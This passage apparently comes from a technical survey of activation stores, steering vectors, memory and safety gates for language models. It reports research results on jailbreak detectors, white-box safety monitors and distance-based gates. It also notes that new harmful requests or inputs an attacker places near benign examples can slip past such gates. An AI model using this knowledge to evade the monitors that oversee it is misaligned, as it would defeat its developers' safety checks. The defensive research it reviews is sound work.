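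The main comparison does not show whether using neighbours works better than a linear classifier, because it includes no plain linear classifier fitted to the same activations. The nearest equivalent is PIShield, a trained classifier that reads the last token's activation at one layer. PIShield flagged every benign input in the test, even though its threshold came from the same validation rule, so its balanced accuracy of 0.45 mostly reflects a failed threshold. EEG-Defender, which compares activations with prototypes of benign and harmful prompts, also scored 0.45. On text alone, it flagged 77% of benign inputs but only 18% of jailbreaks. This is far below chance, which suggests a mismatch between the training and test data more than a general weakness of prototypes.

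The best-performing detector stores no activations. Azov and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a commercial language model, to classify each input, and it had an F1 of 0.93 and a balanced accuracy of 0.94, with almost no false alarms. This method requires sending every input to a second model and waiting for its answer, whereas SALLIE reuses activations that the protected model can compute before it writes anything.

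SALLIE's storage and search time depend on how much of each activation it keeps. Its best settings for images on Gemma-3 use full activations from 17 layers, or about 2.8 billion stored numbers, compared with about 44,000 in total for one linear classifier per layer. Searching the stored activations took about one second per input. Compressing each activation from 2,560 numbers to 64 cut the search to under 50 milliseconds with nearly the same accuracy.

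## Controlled tests of what stored activations can carry

Unlike a gate, which only has to recognise when to intervene, a memory also has to preserve content, so that a model acts as though it remembered an experience from an earlier session. In tests so far, saving activations and adding them back later has partly preserved skills and broad preferences, but mostly not specific facts. Saving the keys and values of the model's own attention mechanism does preserve facts, but it takes far more space.

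### Skills from past attempts

Neural Procedural Memory (NPM) is a memory for AI agents, which carry out tasks by issuing commands and reading the results. Zhao and colleagues had an agent attempt each training task 16 times. When the agent had both succeeded and failed at a task, they compared the activations at the last token of the successful and failed attempts. Within failed attempts, they also compared useless steps, such as repeating a command or issuing one that the environment rejected, with the remaining steps. This lets the system learn from tasks that the agent never completed.

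For a new task, NPM retrieves the eight past tasks with the most similar descriptions. If the successful attempts at those tasks were unusually long, NPM uses the comparisons within failed attempts, because long tasks tend to fail through local errors such as loops. Otherwise it compares whole attempts. It extracts the main direction in which the good and bad activations differ, and adds that vector at layers 17 to 19 of Qwen3 models for every token the agent generates. It tries several strengths and keeps the largest that does not change the next-word probabilities too much.

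The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation, scored by the percentage completed. The other three tests cover online shopping, school science experiments and moving around a grid, and are scored by average reward. "Written workflows" are step-by-step instructions that the system retrieves and adds to the prompt.

| Memory | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Average |
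|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6 | 46.3 | 25.0 | 11.7 | 30.6 |
| One fixed vector (Mass-Mean) | 49.3 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 8.7 | 31.9 |
| NPM | 56.7 | 48.2 | 26.1 | 14.3 | 36.3 |
| Written workflows | 62.7 | 48.9 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 37.9 |
| NPM and written workflows | 66.4 | 53.9 | 31.9 | 15.3 | 41.9 |

About three quarters of NPM's average gain came from ALFWorld. Combining NPM with written workflows gave the best average on all three models that Zhao and colleagues tested, so NPM's vectors seem to add something that the workflows lack.

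One example shows what that might be. An agent had to put two CDs in a safe but could carry only one at a time. With written instructions, it tried to pick up the second CD, ignored the failure, and then repeatedly tried to put a CD it was not holding into the safe. With NPM, it also tried and failed to pick up the second CD, but then it put the first in the safe and went back for the second.

NPM's lead over the fixed vector suggests that choosing relevant past tasks helps. On ALFWorld, however, the lead would be ten tasks if the test set had 134, as the percentages suggest, and the two methods also compute their vectors differently. Zhao and colleagues found more direct evidence by varying how many past examples went into each vector. As the number grew, the parts of the vector associated with specific actions, such as placing an object, peaked at a moderate number and then weakened, while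 the parts associated with general exploration kept growing. Averaging over too many tasks therefore seems to weaken what is specific to each one.

NPM takes up less of the prompt but doesn't produce the first word sooner. Retrieving the examples, building the vector, choosing its strength and reading the prompt take about 293 milliseconds, almost exactly as long as retrieving and reading the written instructions. NPM stores only about 45 kilobytes per past attempt for Qwen3-4B. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it applies one vector throughout a task, so the vector cannot change when the model goes from searching for an object to putting it away.

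### A memory for what users say

Zhao and colleagues assumed that facts and preferences about a user belong in text. Jumle tested that assumption on two models, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-9B. The study was pre-registered, so the claims, measures and rules for judging success were fixed before the experiments began.

Suppose a user says "I can't stand jazz music" and then "I want to discover some new music." Jumle's system runs the second sentence through the model twice, once after the first sentence and once after a reference text. It then computes the shift, which is the weighted average difference between the two sets of activations:

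shift = w₁(h₁ − r₁) + w₂(h₂ − r₂) + … + wₙ(hₙ − rₙ)

Here hₜ is the activation at token t of the second sentence when that sentence follows the user's statement, and rₜ is the activation at the same token when it follows the reference. The weights sum to 1 and are larger where the model is less certain of the next token. Jumle compared three references: the opposite statement ("I'm a huge jazz fan"), no statement, and an average over eight alternatives such as "I can't stand rock music".

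The key comes from the second sentence without the user's statement. It is the average whitened activation over that sentence, scaled to length 1. In this example, the key represents a request for music.

The system stores the shifts in a matrix M that converts keys into shifts. For each new pair, it updates the matrix as follows:

M ← M + (shift − M·key) keyᵀ

The term in brackets is M's current error for that key, so after the update M·key equals the shift exactly. Each statement has three follow-up sentences, so it contributes three pairs.

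In a later session, the system computes a query q from the user's words the same way it computes a key. If the cosine similarity between q and any stored key exceeds the gate's threshold, the system adds αMq to the activations h at three late layers. If the stored keys are orthogonal, a query with a cosine of 0.6 to one key and 0 to the others retrieves 60% of that key's shift. Recall therefore weakens as the match gets worse, which does not happen in kNN-LM.

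### The items, controls and judges

Jumle wrote 41 test items, each with its own separate memory:

- 15 leanings, such as being vegetarian or on a tight budget
- 8 dislikes, such as jazz, alcohol or seafood
- 6 choices of one option among many, such as a home country or favourite genre
- 12 facts, such as a dog's name or the user's job

Most of the test prompts for preferences were open-ended, such as "What should I listen to while I cook dinner?" Some of the prompts for facts were direct questions, and others required the fact without mentioning it, such as a request for a birthday message to the user's sister. Preferences and facts also had yes/no questions, and 50 unrelated prompts were used to check whether the memory interfered where it should not.

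The main comparisons were with no memory and with the statement in the prompt. Four controls tested other explanations for any effect: replacing the shift with a random vector of equal length, using another item's shift, writing the memory from a neutral sentence, and removing the gate.

Qwen3.5-9B labelled the replies. For preferences, a coherent reply scored +1 if its recommendations suited the user and −1 if they went against the user's taste, while neutral and incoherent replies scored 0. For facts, the main measure was "clean use", meaning a coherent reply that used the correct fact about the user. Because Qwen3.5-9B belongs to the same family as the models it graded, Jumle later had four other models relabel all 34,200 replies. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, proved unreliable, as 48% of the replies it labelled as using a fact did not contain the relevant word, compared with 1% for each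 of the other three.

### Facts came back as repeated words

With the gate and a strength of α = 2, about 98% of replies to unrelated prompts were identical, token for token, to those generated without a memory. Without the gate, this fell to 6% on the smaller model and 10% on the larger one. The gate still opened at least once on about 4% of unrelated prompts. If 41 memories had gates that each opened independently at that rate, at least one gate would open on about 81% of unrelated prompts.

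The models rarely used a fact properly when it came from stored activations. Clean use peaked at 15% on the smaller model and 12% on the larger one, compared with 96% and 98% when the fact was in the prompt. Raising the strength produced more mentions but not more clean use. At α = 2, more than 85% of replies on both models mentioned the fact without using it properly, and most of these just repeated it. For example, when asked for the dog's name, one model replied "I Pepper Pepper Pepper" and kept repeating the name.

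Jumle also passed the shifts through the model's output layer, as if each were the final activation, to see what they contained. This method, the logit lens, ranks every word in the vocabulary by how strongly the shift favours it. Halfway through the network, "Pepper" and the other stored words had a median rank of about 70,000 out of 248,000. They reached the top ten only in roughly the last sixth of the layers. The logit lens is unreliable in earlier layers, but the result fits the behaviour, with the shift encoding a word to say at the stage where the model is choosing its next word.

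The memory did not help with yes/no questions such as "Is my dog called Pepper?" either. Without a memory, both models answered "no" to every question, which gives 50% accuracy, and with the fact in the prompt they reached 94%. The stored shift never raised accuracy above 50%. On the larger model, it made "yes" more likely whether or not "yes" was correct.

### Preferences survived weakly, and dislikes could reverse

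Leanings did better than facts. At α = 1, they raised the average preference score by 0.20 on the smaller model and 0.11 on the larger one, compared with 0.72 and 0.81 when the statement was in the prompt. At α = 2, the original judge rated 61% and 41% of replies incoherent, and the improvement was no longer statistically clear. Jumle's registered claim required a gain at both strengths and a clear difference from every control, so it failed on both models.

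The failure depends partly on which judges assess coherence. The claim passed on both models under a majority vote of the three judges from other families, with gains of 0.36 and 0.28 at α = 2. However, those three include the unreliable Llama model, and the claim failed on both models when any one of the three judged alone. These results support the conclusion that leanings transfer to some degree, but not that they transfer reliably.

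The results for dislikes depended on which reference the system subtracted. The table compares the references at α = 1. A positive change in replies means the replies avoided what the user disliked. A positive word score means the stored shift favoured words on the side the user liked, measured at the last layer.

| Reference subtracted | Change in replies, 2B | Change in replies, 9B | Word score, 2B | Word score, 9B |
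|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite statement | +0.23 | +0.25 | +3.7 | +4.2 |
| Nothing | −0.25 | −0.31 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Average of eight alternatives | −0.38 | −0.37 | −10.6 | −11.6 |

Only subtracting the opposite statement preserved the dislike. When the average of alternatives was subtracted instead, the memory moved replies towards the disliked thing for every item on both models. With "I can't stand jazz music" stored, the larger model recommended Miles Davis, Bill Evans or Chet Baker as music for cooking dinner.

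An example shows how this can happen. Suppose "I can't stand jazz" adds 10 units in a "jazz" direction and −3 in an attitude direction, and both affect how likely the model is to recommend jazz. The opposite statement adds 10 and +3, so subtracting it leaves 0 and −6, which discourages jazz. Subtracting nothing leaves 10 and −3, a net push of 7 towards jazz. The alternatives share the attitude but not the topic, so subtracting their average leaves 10 and 0, the strongest push towards jazz. The test results follow the same order. The example assumes the topic affects the recommendation more than the attitude does, which fits earlier evidence, cited by Jumle, that language models represent negation weakly.

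When users stated a positive preference, such as loving cooking, all three references pushed replies in the right direction, because the topic and the attitude align. A developer who tested a memory only on things users like could therefore miss the problem.

The study tested only two models, both from one family, and the dislike results rest on seven items for the smaller model and eight for the larger. Jumle wrote the follow-up sentences and references by hand and did not carry out a planned human check of the labels. Each memory held a single item, so the study does not show what happens when many memories compete.

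### Testing the fixed-average account

Jumle explains the results by treating a stored shift as a fixed average of an effect that attention recomputes for each question. Suppose that producing the name "Pepper" in a 20-token reply takes a push of 10 units at one position and none at the other 19. The average push is 0.5, too weak to produce the name. Multiplying it by 20 restores the push at the right position but also applies it at the other 19, so the model repeats "Pepper". A preference for vegetarian food is relevant at many points in many replies, so averaging weakens it less.

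A follow-up experiment supports the idea that attention retrieves facts when they are needed. Jumle ran the prompt "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" and the same prompt with "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". Copying activations from the first run into the second at the position of the name completely switched the preferred answer from Rocky to Pepper. Copying them at the word "dog" in the question had no effect. The model was reading the name from the place where the user stated it, and a vector added elsewhere cannot imitate this. The test used seven facts, and one of its two models was not part of the main study.

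Research on task vectors, which try to replace worked examples in a prompt with a single vector, has found similar limits. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) compared a constant vector with one computed from each query, and found that the constant vector could not capture how the effect of the examples varied across queries. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues mathematically, using a simplified transformer, that a single injected vector can represent only a narrow class of mappings. In tests on real language models, task vectors for converting letters to uppercase produced the right letter but did not reliably get the case right.

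Evidence from writing style mostly fits too. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, tested vectors for 36 style preferences on two models. Formal tone, bullet points and capital letters, which affect a whole reply, were among the easiest to produce. Rhyme, which matters mainly at the ends of lines, was among the hardest. Third-person writing was also among the hardest, even though it affects a whole reply. Many vectors worked less well for summaries and emails than for the short questions used to create them, as expected if each vector is an average over a particular set of situations.

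Some of Jumle's own results fit the averaging idea less well. Being vegetarian or vegan strongly affected replies, but having coeliac disease or lactose intolerance had no effect, although all four should affect most questions about food. The reversed dislikes do not test the averaging idea, because they follow from what the system subtracts and from weak negation, and could occur even if the shift varied with each question.

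The poor results for facts could also arise because Jumle's system records the shift while the model reads the user's follow-up sentence, not while it answers a question about the fact. If the model fetches "Pepper" only when it needs the name, much of the relevant activity happens after the recording ends. The system then adds the shift at every position where the gate is open. Adding it only where the name belongs would help show whether the main problem is the averaging or the repeated addition.

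A vector can deliver a fact if either the vector or the model reading it has been trained for that purpose. GRACE's trained vectors reliably correct the model's answers to the questions they were trained on, but rarely to rephrasings of those questions. Jumle notes that a similar matrix memory can carry facts when researchers train the model to read it. So the results show the limits of adding an untrained average to a model that never learned to use one, not the limits of stored vectors in general.

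### Steering through the attention cache

An alternative is to put the saved information where attention can retrieve it. At each layer, attention heads turn every token's activation into an attention key and an attention value. For each new token, a head compares an attention query with all the earlier attention keys and takes a weighted average of the corresponding attention values. Models save these keys and values in a key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

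An external rule, such as nearest-neighbour search, selects what to retrieve by store key, whereas the model selects by attention key, using matching rules it learned in training, and can draw on a different part of the cache at every token.

Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, used the cache to encourage small models to reason step by step. They built pairs of prompts, one with worked examples that included the reasoning and one with examples that gave only the answer, and averaged the difference in attention keys and values at the last token of the prompt. For a new question, they added this average difference once, at the corresponding position in every layer's cache. The addition is still a fixed average, but its effect on each later token depends on how strongly that token attends to that position.

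Across six models and four reasoning tests, cache steering scored higher than the unmodified model in 20 of 24 cases, but higher than the instruction "Let's think step by step" in only 13. On Llama 3.1 70B, it raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 66.2% to 73.6%, while the instruction lowered it to 62.7%. Replies also became longer, going from an average of 156 tokens to 297 for Llama 3.1 8B. Generation took about 10 milliseconds per token with or without cache steering, and about 15 with ordinary activation steering.

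The cached vectors could also carry a style of reasoning. In a test of 20 questions on a 360-million-parameter model, 95% of replies followed a step-by-step format and 90% reasoned by analogy when the corresponding vector was used. Only 15% followed an unusual format with premises and inferences in brackets. These are general habits that even a fixed average should be able to convey, so the experiment does not show whether the vectors could carry facts.

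### Memory Inception: a bank of cached text

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cache a whole passage of text as a reminder for the model, such as a personality description or advice on solving physics problems. They run the passage through the model and save its attention keys and values in a separate bank that only selected layers and heads can read. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they use 5 of the 48 layers, chosen because their attention queries match the reminder well. They save the keys without the usual position information, so the bank has no fixed place in the conversation.

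Each selected head reads the conversation and the bank separately, then mixes the results. If s₁ to s_M are the scores between the current attention query and the bank's M attention keys, the bank's strength is

β = ln[(exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_M)) ÷ M] + gain

where the gain is an adjustable setting. Dividing by M stops a long reminder from dominating merely because of its length. To simplify the calculation for Qwen3, Liu and colleagues fix the conversation's strength at 0, so a single bank's share of the mixture is exp(β) ÷ (1 + exp(β)). A bank with β = 1 supplies 73% of the head's output, and one with β = −2 supplies 12%. The share responds to how well the bank matches the query, but not to how well the conversation does.

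They compared this with putting the guidance in the prompt and with CAA, which adds a fixed steering vector. The personality score is the change in the desired trait minus the average change in the others. The style score measures how much better the model's replies match a newly requested style than the old one. Quality is rated on a ten-point scale.

| Test | Model | Prompt | CAA | Memory Inception |
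|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personality questionnaire | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Personality questionnaire | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Change of style: match | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.18 | 1.55 | 1.52 |
| Change of style: quality | Llama 3.1 8B | 7.58 | 7.34 | 7.00 |
| Change of style: match | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Change of style: quality | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.54 | 8.44 | 7.75 |
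| University physics | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75.4% | – | 76.9% |
| Applied mathematics (HARDMath) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.3% | – | 63.8% |

Memory Inception beat CAA on both personality comparisons but had mixed results against prompting. Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that it outperformed prompting on HARDMath, but prompting did better in their results. Prompting also did better on every overall personality score on an additional model, gpt-oss-120b.

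On Qwen3, Memory Inception changed style better than the prompt did but with lower quality, and the prompt in that comparison stayed the same after the user asked for a new style. Liu and colleagues also tried replacing the prompt at that point. In 16-turn conversations where the style changed from dismissive to anxious, the replaced prompt scored 4.17 for style match and 6.27 for quality, compared with 2.74 and 4.79 for Memory Inception. Memory Inception still matched the new style better when the change was from assertive to warm.

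The bank is much smaller than a cached prompt. Each entry uses 10 kilobytes, compared with 96 for a token in Qwen3's ordinary cache, because it is stored at only five layers. Liu and colleagues estimate that the bank uses 6 to 118 times less memory overall, depending on the task. The larger estimates are presumably also due to their counting a shared bank only once. The tests covered guidance and style, not whether such a small bank could preserve facts about a user.

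### Full caches can preserve facts

Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested whether a complete cache could replace reprocessing a long conversation. Li computed the conversation's cache separately, adjusted the attention keys for their new position, and inserted the cache before a question about the conversation. On 1,540 questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of long-term conversational memory, the accuracy of three Qwen3 models stayed within 1.5 percentage points of their accuracy with reprocessing. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.7 points lower with the cache than with reprocessing.

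The success supports Jumle's view that facts need to be where attention can reach them. However, a full cache takes a lot of storage because it has entries for every token at every layer. The LoCoMo conversations have a median length of about 19,700 tokens, which would take up about 1.9 gigabytes at the 96 kilobytes per token that Liu and colleagues give for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The method also inserts the entire conversation, so it does not have to find the right memory.

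Li's other experiments suggest that attention does not always work everything out afresh for each question. In one test, the prompt said that an order could be cancelled only if its status was "pending". Li changed the cached entry for the status to "shipped" but left the rest of the cache alone, and the model still acted as if the order were pending. It had worked out the conclusion while reading the prompt and stored it at later tokens, such as punctuation marks. When Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering, it read the status again and made the right decision.

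This is compatible with Jumle's dog-name experiment, in which the model only had to copy the name. Li also found that the original entry mattered more when the answer was almost a direct quotation. In both cases the model read the information from particular positions in the cache, which an averaged shift does not provide.

Because each cached entry reflects the text before it, caching pieces of text separately can also lose connections between facts. Li tested Llama 3.1 8B on decisions where one line specified which setting mattered and another gave that setting's value. The model made the same decision as with a freshly computed cache 76% of the time when both lines were in the same cached block, but only 46% of the time when they were in separate blocks. Splitting two unrelated facts across blocks reduced agreement by only four percentage points.

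## Tests on unfamiliar inputs and changed models

Most of the tests so far used one unchanged model and took their stored examples and test inputs from similar sources. In practice, users send inputs unlike anything in the store. Operators also apply models to new subjects, where they can supply a new store, and developers update models, which can make the saved keys out of date. A gate can stop irrelevant examples from harming the model's output, and a new store can greatly improve next-word prediction in a new domain. There is less evidence on outdated keys, and the results are more mixed.

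### A gate based on distance

COBRAS, Dalili and colleagues' steering system, stores activations from desired and undesired behaviour. For truthfulness, these come from questions paired with true and false answers. COBRAS scales every activation to length 1 and measures distance as the angle between two activations. It moves a new activation towards the desired examples and away from the undesired ones, usually in ten small steps, and then restores its original length.

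Nearby examples influence the direction of steering only slightly more than distant ones. COBRAS weights an example at angle d by exp(−d² ÷ 2D²), where D is the angle to the farthest example in its set, and also by how the two sets of examples pair up. The first weighting gives even the farthest example 61% of the weight of an exact match. When Dalili and colleagues gave every example equal weight, the truthfulness score fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%. The stored examples matter much more for deciding whether to steer.

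For that decision, they designed a nearest-neighbour gate that works with any steering method:

g = 1 ÷ (1 + (ρ ÷ ρ_ref)^γ)

new h = h + g × (steered h − h)

Here ρ is the distance from the prompt's last activation to its 32nd nearest undesired example. Using the 32nd prevents any single example from deciding the outcome. The reference distance ρ_ref is the 98th percentile of the same measurement among the undesired examples. The system calculates g once per prompt and uses it for the whole reply.

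With γ = 200, the gate is close to an on-off switch. Its value, g, is 0.5 when ρ equals the reference distance, 0.88 when ρ is 1% below it, 0.12 when ρ is 1% above it, and about 0.00006 when ρ is 5% above it.

Dalili and colleagues fitted four steering methods to TruthfulQA and tested them on Llama 3.1 8B with and without this gate. Among these methods, CAA adds a fixed vector, SphericalSteer rotates activations towards a fixed direction, and ODESteer recalculates its direction as it steers. The truthfulness score is the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. GSM8K consists of arithmetic word problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

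| Method | Truthfulness, without and with gate | GSM8K, without and with gate | MMLU, without and with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | 61.0%, 58.6% | 15.8%, 48.9% | 59.8%, 61.6% |
| ODESteer | 62.5%, 58.2% | 20.4%, 49.5% | 60.4%, 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | 63.5%, 61.7% | 1.0%, 47.3% | 45.5%, 61.6% |
| COBRAS | 68.1%, 63.6% | 1.3%, 47.7% | 48.5%, 61.6% |

The unsteered model scored 43.0% on truthfulness, 48.7% on GSM8K and 61.6% on MMLU. The gate restored nearly normal performance on GSM8K and MMLU but lowered truthfulness by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Every method kept more than three quarters of its original truthfulness gain.

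This success depended on a well-placed threshold. The typical TruthfulQA prompt was at the 96th percentile of the reference distances and the typical GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, so a threshold at the 98th happened to separate them. Raising it to the 99.5th percentile increased COBRAS's truthfulness score from 65.5% to 69.2% in a single run but reduced its GSM8K score from 47.5% to 11.6%. Lowering it to the 90th reduced the truthfulness score to 44.7%, barely above the unsteered model's score.

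The best threshold also varied by model. On Mistral 7B, the 98th percentile blocked most of the useful steering and gave a truthfulness score of 42.7%. The 99.5th percentile gave a score of 59.5% with no loss on GSM8K. A developer who copied the Llama setting would have lost most of the benefit without seeing any damage elsewhere.

Part of the difficulty is that the gate sets the reference distance using activations from questions with answers, but at run time it measures a prompt that has no answer yet. Even familiar prompts therefore look unusual.

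### COBRAS's own support gate

COBRAS has a separate gate that avoids this mismatch by comparing prompts with prompts. It first calculates how well the examples surround a prompt x:

u(x) = −ln(S₊(x) × S₋(x))

S₊ is a weighted sum over the desired examples in which closer ones count for much more, and S₋ is the same for the undesired examples. A high u means little support. The gate then finds r, the share of familiar reference prompts that have a lower u than x, and sets

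g = min(1, (1 − r) ÷ (1 − p))

The coverage p is the percentile at which steering begins to weaken. With p = 0.7, a prompt at the 60th percentile gets full steering, one at the 85th gets half, and one with a higher u than every reference prompt gets none.

Dalili and colleagues measured how well u separates TruthfulQA from four other test sets. They report AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar prompt has a higher u than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance. The table also shows the average g with p = 0.7.

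| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B: AUROC | Llama 3.1 8B: average g | Mistral 7B: AUROC | Mistral 7B: average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (familiar) | – | 85.1% | – | 85.1% |
| Natural Questions | 83.8% | 49.9% | 94.9% | 15.9% |
| TriviaQA | 89.9% | 30.5% | 91.7% | 25.1% |
| GSM8K | 97.8% | 7.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| MMLU | 100.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | under 0.1% |

The near-perfect results for GSM8K and MMLU partly reflect the form of the prompts. Dalili and colleagues point out that prompts for those two tests include worked examples in their own formats, whereas Natural Questions and TriviaQA reuse the TruthfulQA instruction. The gate may therefore have been responding to the layout as well as the subject. An arithmetic question in the TruthfulQA format would better test whether it detects unfamiliar tasks.

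Changing p trades accuracy for truthfulness more gradually than changing the nearest-neighbour threshold does. On Llama, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increased the truthfulness score from 62.1% to 66.3%, while accuracy fell from 66.9% to 60.3% on Natural Questions and from 49.7% to 43.6% on GSM8K. Mistral's GSM8K score did not change over the same range, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept its unsteered accuracy on all four other tests. Removing the gate from COBRAS on Llama cut GSM8K accuracy to 0.6%.

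The choice of distance measure matters more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. A version of COBRAS that used straight-line distances instead of angles scored only about two points lower on truthfulness, but its GSM8K score fell from 49.5% to 15.1%. Dalili and colleagues had recalibrated its gate to the same coverage, so it allowed about as much steering as before on familiar prompts but far more on arithmetic.

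### Distance as a guide to reliability

A distance gate relies on the assumption that stored examples are less useful for more distant inputs. *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (2025) supports this assumption. Its steering vectors transferred better between languages with similar activations and worked best on test data that resembled the data used to create them.

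*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors intended to make a model's written reasoning acknowledge a cue in its prompt. Vectors from every training dataset worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. One vector transferred well to other datasets even though it pointed in a different direction from the rest. On Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets pointed in moderately similar directions but had no clear effect on behaviour. Developers therefore can't reliably predict from the similarity between vectors whether they will work, and have to test them on the new inputs.

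Stored examples can also support a classifier that generalises better than one trained directly on activations. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) represent each input by its angles to a few hundred stored examples, called anchors, and train a linear classifier on those angles. They trained both kinds of linear classifier to predict correct answers on one set of mathematics problems and tested them on another. The anchor-based classifier had an AUROC of 75.3%, and the one trained directly on activations had 63.0%. The two were about equal at recognising unsafe replies to a new collection of prompts, with AUROCs of 77.9% and 78.3% respectively.

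The results also depended on which collection supplied the anchors. When Bakker and Louizos changed both the model and the data, the safety classifier scored 65.1% with anchors from curated prompts and tests on real conversations, and 79.6% with the two collections swapped. The real conversations were farther from the curated anchors, which suggests that poor coverage caused some of the loss.

### What to do when nothing is near

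Closing the gate on inputs far from the stored examples is safe only if the model handles those inputs safely without steering. That is a reasonable assumption for arithmetic questions, but not for new kinds of harmful request. Suppose a store contains requests for malware, and a close match makes the system steer the model towards refusal. A request for help with a new type of fraud may be far from every entry, so the gate stays closed and the model responds as it would have without the system. Distance alone cannot distinguish this request from a harmless arithmetic question, because both may be far from the stored examples.

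K-CAST and SALLIE take a vote among the labels of the nearest entries, however far away those entries are. They therefore act on every unfamiliar input, but the label they act on may be irrelevant to it.

The opposite default is to intervene or refuse when an input is not close to anything familiar. HiddenDetect, which Azov and colleagues describe, comes close to this by scoring an input as more harmful the further its activations are from benign reference points. Such a system can detect a new attack without an example of it, but it can also flag harmless inputs because they are new.

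The support gate's results give a rough idea of how much ordinary use would suffer if a system intervened more strongly on unfamiliar inputs. If a system used the same examples and distances but intervened with strength 1 − g, its average strength on Llama would be about 15% on TruthfulQA, the familiar data. On ordinary questions, it would be 50% for Natural Questions, about 70% for TriviaQA and 100% for MMLU. If the intervention were a refusal, the model would be of little use outside the subject its stored examples cover.

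A broader collection of benign examples would reduce these false alarms, but when attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce many more false alarms than detected attacks. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack and the system flags 5% of harmless prompts as unfamiliar, 100,000 prompts would produce about 5,000 false alarms and at most 100 detected attacks. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) therefore evaluates detectors at false-alarm rates as low as 0.1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms in this example.

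Learned gates can also raise many false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained linear classifiers to detect harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording. The classifiers flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts in a different collection of benign prompts that sound harmful, because they had partly learned to detect the appearance of harm.

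The default should depend on which mistake does more harm. A system that improves writing style can safely do nothing when an input is far from its stored examples. One that guards against dangerous requests could send unfamiliar inputs to a slower and more accurate check, so that a false alarm causes a delay instead of a refusal. This would still miss harmful inputs that seem familiar, including any that an attacker has crafted to lie near benign examples.

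Regular updates reduce the number of inputs that fall outside the examples. *JailbreaksOverTime* shows the value of keeping up with new attacks, though its detector reads text rather than activations. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a detector trained only on the first month of data caught 98.0% (±2 points) of jailbreaks, while one retrained every week caught 99.8%. Weekly retraining worked equally well when the detector supplied its own labels. With a store of activations, an operator could add new examples without retraining, though the thresholds might need adjusting.

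### Supplying a store for a new domain

An operator who knows in advance that the subject will change can replace the store. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this with a model trained on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Its perplexity on books was 34.84. Adding a store built from 0.7 billion tokens of books lowered this to 20.47, while a model trained on the books reached 11.89. The store therefore closed about half of the gap in log perplexity between the two models, without changing any weights.

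A higher λ (0.65) works best in a new domain, but it makes errors in the store more serious. An operator serving several subjects would also need a way to choose the store and λ for each input.

*Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara, 2022) compares a new store with additional training, using a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters and seven collections of text. The additional training kept the original weights fixed and trained small modules, called adapters, inserted into every layer. The table gives perplexities.

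| Text | Store entries (millions) | GPT-2 | GPT-2 with new store | GPT-2 with adapters | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News (XSum) | 99.5 | 22.45 | 17.01 | 18.95 | 15.30 |
| News (XL-Sum) | 100.0 | 24.87 | 19.39 | 21.84 | 18.12 |
| Scientific papers | 77.3 | 56.83 | 24.38 | 24.97 | 17.81 |
| Science questions | 1.0 | 22.15 | 14.71 | 16.09 | 12.88 |
| Government reports | 10.5 | 19.32 | 14.87 | 14.72 | 13.08 |
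| Books | 4.5 | 21.15 | 20.60 | 20.45 | 20.22 |
| Conversations | 0.4 | 46.86 | 39.99 | 32.26 | 31.48 |

The new store did better than adapters on four of the seven collections, and combining the two was best on all seven. Adapters had their clearest advantage on conversations, which had the smallest store. But store size was not the only factor, since a store of only one million entries did better than adapters on science questions.

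A general store can compensate for a shortage of text in the new domain. Bhardwaj and colleagues also built a store from a billion tokens of Wikipedia and measured how often the correct word appeared among the neighbours. As they shrank the news store, this frequency fell sharply when they searched it alone but stayed fairly steady when they searched both stores. They also trained a small network to adjust the neighbours' weights for each domain. The network improved perplexity, usually modestly, but took about 60 milliseconds per token.

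These experiments used small models and measured only prediction. With the larger Llama-3-8B, Geng and colleagues' mathematics store lowered perplexity on textbooks by less than 3% and did not improve arithmetic. Changing the store adapts a model's vocabulary and phrasing much more reliably than its ability to solve problems in the new domain.

### When the model itself changes

A stored key is only meaningful for the model that produced it. Updating the model changes the activations a text produces, so a new query for that text may no longer be near its old key.

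How much a model's activations change depends on the kind of update. Tsatsos compared four base models with versions trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, a process called distillation. For the same prompt, the cosine similarity between the old and new activations was 0.79 to 0.96. The similarity was at least 0.9998 for versions trained only with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

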